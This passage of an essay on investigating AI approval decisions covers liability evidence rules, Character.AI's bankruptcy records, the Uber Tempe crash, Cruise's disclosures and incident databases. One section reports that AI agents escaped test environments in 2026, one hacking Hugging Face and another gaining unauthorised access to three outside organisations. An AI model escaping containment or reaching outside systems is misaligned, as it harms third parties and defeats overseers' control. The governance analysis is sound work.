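The duty covers only evidence the supplier still has. If the supplier lawfully deleted the log of 10 March 2030 that September, it hasn't withheld the log from a patient who sues in 2031. A court can still presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. It can also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to the directive's preamble, this can include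 a product without the legally required means of logging its operation. A supplier that never built the logging the AI Act requires could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that built it and deleted the entries on schedule.

The directive is less helpful for finding out why anyone approved the assistant. Liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a supplier can be liable even if the person who approved the product was sincere and careful. A judge may therefore order the supplier to disclose its test results but see no need for the emails in which managers discussed them. If national law allows it, the supplier can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge. That defence depends on what science could have revealed, so the managers' beliefs hardly matter.

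The hospital's own approval would usually fall outside the directive, because the hospital didn't make the product. The patient could sue the hospital under national negligence law, with whatever access to documents that country allows.

### Who keeps the records when a company fails

All these powers depend on somebody still holding the evidence. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A buyer won its platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, which still needed court approval.

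When a company files for bankruptcy in the United States, most private lawsuits against it pause automatically, including discovery. Its staff leave, and its chat, email and cloud storage accounts may close when nobody pays for them. The records that explain a release are the most likely to be lost, because a buyer has little commercial use for a committee's minutes from two years ago. User data is worth more to a buyer. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

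Character.AI (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, says that user data will move to the buyer, except for accounts and data belonging to under-18s. This is a sensible protection for children, but it means the company that will run the service won't have the conversations most likely to matter in a claim about a child. Those conversations will remain available as evidence if what is left of Character.AI keeps them securely until the claims are over. If it deletes them to save money or protect privacy, a family without its own copy may be unable to show what the chatbot wrote. Someone also needs to keep the approval records, and the announcement about user data doesn't settle who will.

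A claimant has to act before the sale closes. Their lawyers can ask the bankruptcy court to order preservation of the old company's records, and to make the buyer keep them and give access to them for a fixed number of years. Bankruptcy rules also let creditors seek permission to question people about the company's conduct without filing a separate lawsuit.

Bankruptcy can open records that attorney-client privilege had kept closed. In *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a trustee who takes over a bankrupt corporation can waive its privilege. A trustee may be willing to do so because they have no personal reputation to protect and may want to sue the former managers. If the triage assistant's supplier failed and a trustee took charge, the patient might get to read legal advice about the release that the supplier would have withheld while it was in business. If the managers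 kept running the company during the bankruptcy, they would probably keep control of the privilege too.

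## Investigations by safety agencies, regulators and companies

The patient's lawyers examine the approval to show that somebody is liable, while a safety investigator examines it to prevent another accident. The investigator may care about details that would hardly matter in court, such as whether the committee received its papers only the night before the meeting.

The purpose of an inquiry affects what people will tell investigators. Suppose the committee's chair voted for the triage assistant after reading only a one-page summary of the 300 test conversations. The chair might admit this to someone who wants to improve the committee's procedures, but probably not to someone who could end the chair's career. Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed nine safety-critical American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that reporting systems rarely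 serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require opposite designs.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to learn from them. It can't fine a company or change a safety rule, and it doesn't determine liability. Federal law bars people from using any part of an NTSB report in a civil suit for damages over the accident it covers. But the NTSB's rules let courts admit individual investigators' factual reports, and a victim can still demand the underlying company records through discovery. Wei and Heim think the board's lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to cooperate with it.

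### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. At the wheel was an operator, an Uber employee whose job was to take over in an emergency.

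The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which the board adopted 20 months after the crash, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, before sounding an alert and starting to slow the car gently. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

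The operator told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's log showed no activity at the time, and police obtained streaming records showing that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the drive. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

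To explain Uber's part in the crash, investigators had to work back from the car's behaviour to decisions the company had made months earlier, including one about emergency braking. After the one-second delay, the car was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The vehicle data are good evidence of how this design worked, but the evidence for Uber's reason is weaker. Uber told investigators that false alarms might have made the car manoeuvre violently for no reason. This is plausible, but Uber said it after the crash, and the NTSB doesn't cite a document from the time to support it.

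Uber later removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But its cars were by then driving at no more than 25 mph, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Uber had exaggerated the problem.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research organisation's test on a closed course also favoured Volvo's system.

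Those tests show what Uber gave up by switching the system off, but not what it knew at the time. Uber and Volvo solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash. An investigator would want to know whether anyone had proposed the same work in 2017, and how long they expected it to take, before criticising the earlier decision.

The third decision was to staff each test car with one person instead of two. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and another made notes. According to her training record, the operator switched to working alone on 25 October 2017, less than five months before the crash. Uber told the investigators that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. The second reason is easier to believe because it doesn't flatter the company. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce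 Landsberg, said Uber had dropped the observer partly because "everything was going so well". He may be right, but the board doesn't attribute that reason to Uber in its own account of the decision, and a reader could easily mistake his inference for a manager's explanation.

Uber's disciplinary records are the best evidence of what it knew before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company used video from inside its cars to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone rules. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones at the wheel, yet it had removed the second operator, who was most likely to notice, from its cars.

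However, Uber kept records only of the checks that found a violation. Eighteen violations would suggest that phone use was rare if managers had checked 10,000 shifts, but routine if they had checked 50. Uber said that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation, so even complete records would probably have overstated how common phone use was.

The findings on safety management come from ordinary paperwork. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* draws on company policies, the operator's training file, an email reminding supervisors about fatigue, and two reviews that Uber commissioned after the crash. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also did the job of safety manager. The factual report mentions a technical system safety team, which makes Uber look a little less negligent than the board's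 summary does. The finding that Uber had no plan is fairly secure, because the company had every reason to produce one if it existed.

Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators said they met them regularly, but its software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Somebody at Uber clearly understood the hazard. The NTSB attributes the failure to manage it to the group as a whole, so it remains unclear whether the people who cleared the software for public roads knew about the gap.

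Uber helped to compile some of this record. It was a party to the investigation, along with Volvo and Arizona's transport department, and the operations group's two listed members were an NTSB investigator and Uber's head of system safety. This gave the NTSB access to people who understood the system, but it also gave Uber a chance to influence the account. The final report is too critical for anyone to think that Uber controlled it. Outsiders can also check much of the evidence, because the NTSB published more than 400 pages of reports and supporting documents before it assigned a cause (Fortune, 2019).

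### The law firm's report on Cruise

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The next day, Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators.

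Cruise (2024) published the law firm's report in January, although every page was marked as legally privileged. The lawyers had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and records. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but they didn't interview any regulators. Their inquiry didn't cover the safety of the cars or Cruise's safety processes, so the report can't explain why Cruise approved its taxis to carry passengers without a driver, or why it accepted a design that allowed a car to pull over with someone underneath.

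The lawyers concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its first meetings with regulators and city officials, but had not pointed out the dragging. Staff expected officials to watch the video and ask questions. Poor internet connections probably stopped officials from seeing it properly in three of the meetings. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality, among other things, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intentionally misled the regulators.

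The lawyers' timeline shows how a few hours can matter when judging intent. At 1:12 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise vice-president asked for a clip that would end just after the pedestrian landed in front of the taxi. The lawyers knew of no conclusive evidence that any executive had learned of the dragging before 3:45 a.m., when an engineer first told colleagues across the company, so the request is weaker evidence of a plan to hide the dragging than it looks out of context. Cruise's conduct later that day is much harder to excuse. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials, and the company went on giving the media an incomplete account.

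The finding on intent does not establish that Cruise was honest. The lawyers relied mainly on Cruise's employees and records, and they could not determine which video the DMV had seen. By the time they learned that two members of the remote team that monitors accidents may have seen the taxi moving, Cruise had made large layoffs. One of the two team members declined an interview, the other didn't reply, and a private law firm could not compel them. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation never established exactly what that team saw.

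Prosecutors had stronger powers. When the report came out, Cruise confirmed that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating the company, according to IoT World Today. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had given federal road safety regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The DMV's evidence was harder for outsiders to see than the NTSB's. MuckRock's *Cruise incident (Department of Motor Vehicles)* shows that when someone requested the DMV's records of the crash under California's public records law, the DMV withheld them, citing an exemption for licensing investigations.

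| | NTSB | Regulator | Company's law firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Preventing another accident | Enforcing the rules | Answering the client's questions |
| Access | Can compel evidence, and gets technical help from the companies involved | Can demand evidence within its legal powers | Whatever the client provides; nobody else has to cooperate |
| Independence | No rules of its own to defend, but it relies on companies' expertise | Independent of the company, but may have approved its activities | The client pays and sets the scope |
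| Use of findings | Public, with a bar on using the report in damages suits | Can support fines or a suspension; the evidence may stay secret | The client usually decides whether to publish |

A company can learn a lot from an inquiry by its own lawyers, and Cruise's lawyers were frank in places. But anyone using such a report to reconstruct an approval should first check whether the company asked its lawyers to examine that decision.

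### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that OpenAI's incident happened in July during cybersecurity evaluations, in environments meant to keep the models off the internet.

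The relevant approval here was the decision, made before any release, to run each test and rely on the environment to contain the agent. Testing a model's hacking ability can be a sensible precaution, so an agent's escape doesn't by itself show that the decision was careless. An investigator would want to know who authorised the test, what evidence they had that the containment would hold, and what they had arranged to do if it didn't.

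Press accounts of the companies' disclosures cover what the agents reached in much more detail than the approval decisions. The European Commission's AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny. It asked for more information on subjects including security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use. The answers could reveal much about the approvals, but even a thorough description of a company's security procedures could leave out who decided they were good enough for a particular test.

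The Commission may also face a dispute about its authority. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and some argue that an exemption for research excludes such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine the decision to release a model but not an earlier decision to test it, even if the test did more damage. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month. Faisal says the decision on whether to open them may be delayed until January.

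In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Because the agency enforces the law against unfair and deceptive practices, it is likely to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Internal warnings about containment would be relevant to that comparison and to explaining why the tests went ahead.

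Both inquiries could lead to penalties or legal orders, so an engineer who had doubts about a test is unlikely to volunteer them.

### What incident databases leave out

Researchers comparing many AI failures usually start with public databases. The two main general ones are the AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. When *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) examined them, both relied on members of the public to submit media reports. By September 2023, the AI Incident Database held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents.

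The databases take their entries from news stories, so they miss most of what an investigation of an approval needs. A journalist might learn that the triage assistant gave bad advice and which company made it, but would rarely have the committee's minutes or the 300 test transcripts. If no journalist covers the case, it may not appear at all. Wei and Heim say that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents, and that industry and government have not supported them enough. They contrast the databases with an American directory of dam failures, which includes material from federal programmes, engineers and professional organisations.

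The databases' classification schemes don't help much either. Sidhu and colleagues describe several that sort incidents by technical cause or type of harm, and an editor could fill in every category without recording who approved the system. Definitions of an incident also differ, since the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires actual harm.

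Near misses are especially useful for judging an approval, because they show what an organisation could have learned before anyone got hurt. If nurses had caught the triage assistant giving dangerous advice five times in 2029, the hospital would find it much harder to call the harm of March 2030 unforeseeable. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses.

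A count of earlier incidents also needs some detail to be useful. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber. The few cases in which the test car hit something, or the operator had to take over, were more informative about the driving system.

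Sidhu and colleagues published monitoring guidelines and an incident report template in 2026, one of several proposals that year for collecting better evidence. They also listed basic open questions, such as whether the same failure in many hospitals counts as one incident or many. The answer affects what an investigator asks for, because the failures may all follow one supplier's decision to release a system but separate decisions by hospitals to adopt it.

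In May the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on managing AI incidents. Turri, of Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a compulsory repository under federal oversight, a way for engineers to report failures anonymously, and links between incident reports and government registers of AI systems. These were Turri's own suggestions, not NIST policy. The registers could be particularly helpful for reconstructing why a system was approved, because officials would describe its purpose and name those responsible before anything went wrong. A later reader could then tell whether the company had redefined the purpose after an accident.

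Ezell and colleagues' framework matches possible causes of an incident to the records that could confirm them, which would help investigators decide what to request. But someone still needs the authority to obtain those records, which templates and databases don't provide.

### A standing AI investigation body

Dixon and Frase recommended an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, as transport safety boards do for crashes. Like the US National Transportation Safety Board, it would make recommendations rather than punish anyone.

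The Tempe investigation is a good argument for keeping the investigating body separate from the regulators. The NTSB found that Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests had contributed to the crash. According to IEEE Spectrum, state bodies told NTSB investigators that they had not collected any safety information from the companies. A state agency investigating the crash would have had an obvious reason to give the state's weak oversight less attention.

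A permanent body would also see many approvals. A hospital that investigates one triage accident in a decade can't easily tell whether 300 test conversations is unusually few. Investigators who had examined 20 similar approvals could say what other hospitals did, and whether the same supplier had given them all the same overconfident test report.

One objection is that no single agency could have enough expertise. AI systems are used in hospitals, banks and weapons, and AI companies can pay engineers far more than a government can. The NTSB gets expertise by letting companies take part in its investigations, which makes it somewhat less independent. But approvals have a lot in common across industries, because somebody has to compare evidence with a standard and accept the remaining risk. A small permanent staff could specialise in those decisions and bring in outside experts for each case,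 such as emergency doctors for one involving triage.

Governments could also add AI specialists to existing safety bodies, such as England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates hospital care without assigning blame. For the triage assistant, this would probably work better than creating a new agency, since the investigators would know how emergency departments work. It would work less well for an agent that escapes from a developer's test environment, because no existing safety body is clearly responsible for investigating that.

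A more serious objection is that a detailed account of how an agent escaped could reveal trade secrets or help someone repeat the escape. Wei and Heim note that sharing information about security weaknesses carries risks, while sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. Investigators can usually explain an approval without publishing the technical method. For example, they can say that a manager relied on an untested barrier and that two engineers had objected, without describing how the agent got past the barrier. The investigating body should have to give a reason for each omission, because a company will otherwise be tempted to call embarrassing emails security-sensitive.

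Injured people may also suspect that a no-blame inquiry protects the company. Their concern is reasonable if confidentiality covers the evidence as well as the final report. They have much less reason for concern under an arrangement like the NTSB's, where they can still sue and demand the original records.

Full investigations are expensive, and the NTSB spent 20 months on a single crash. If an AI body had investigated just one in 20 of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by September 2023, it would have had to complete about 27 inquiries. Its advice might also be ignored. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety self-assessments from companies testing self-driving systems, but it could not force the regulators to act. By then only 16 developers had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 had permits to test in California alone.

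The cost would be easier to justify if the body fully investigated only a few severe or unfamiliar cases each year. For the rest, it could have the power to order companies to preserve their records as soon as it learned of an incident, which would cost less than a full investigation. In the triage case, such an order could still have protected the committee's emails and the supplier's test results, but not the conversation log.
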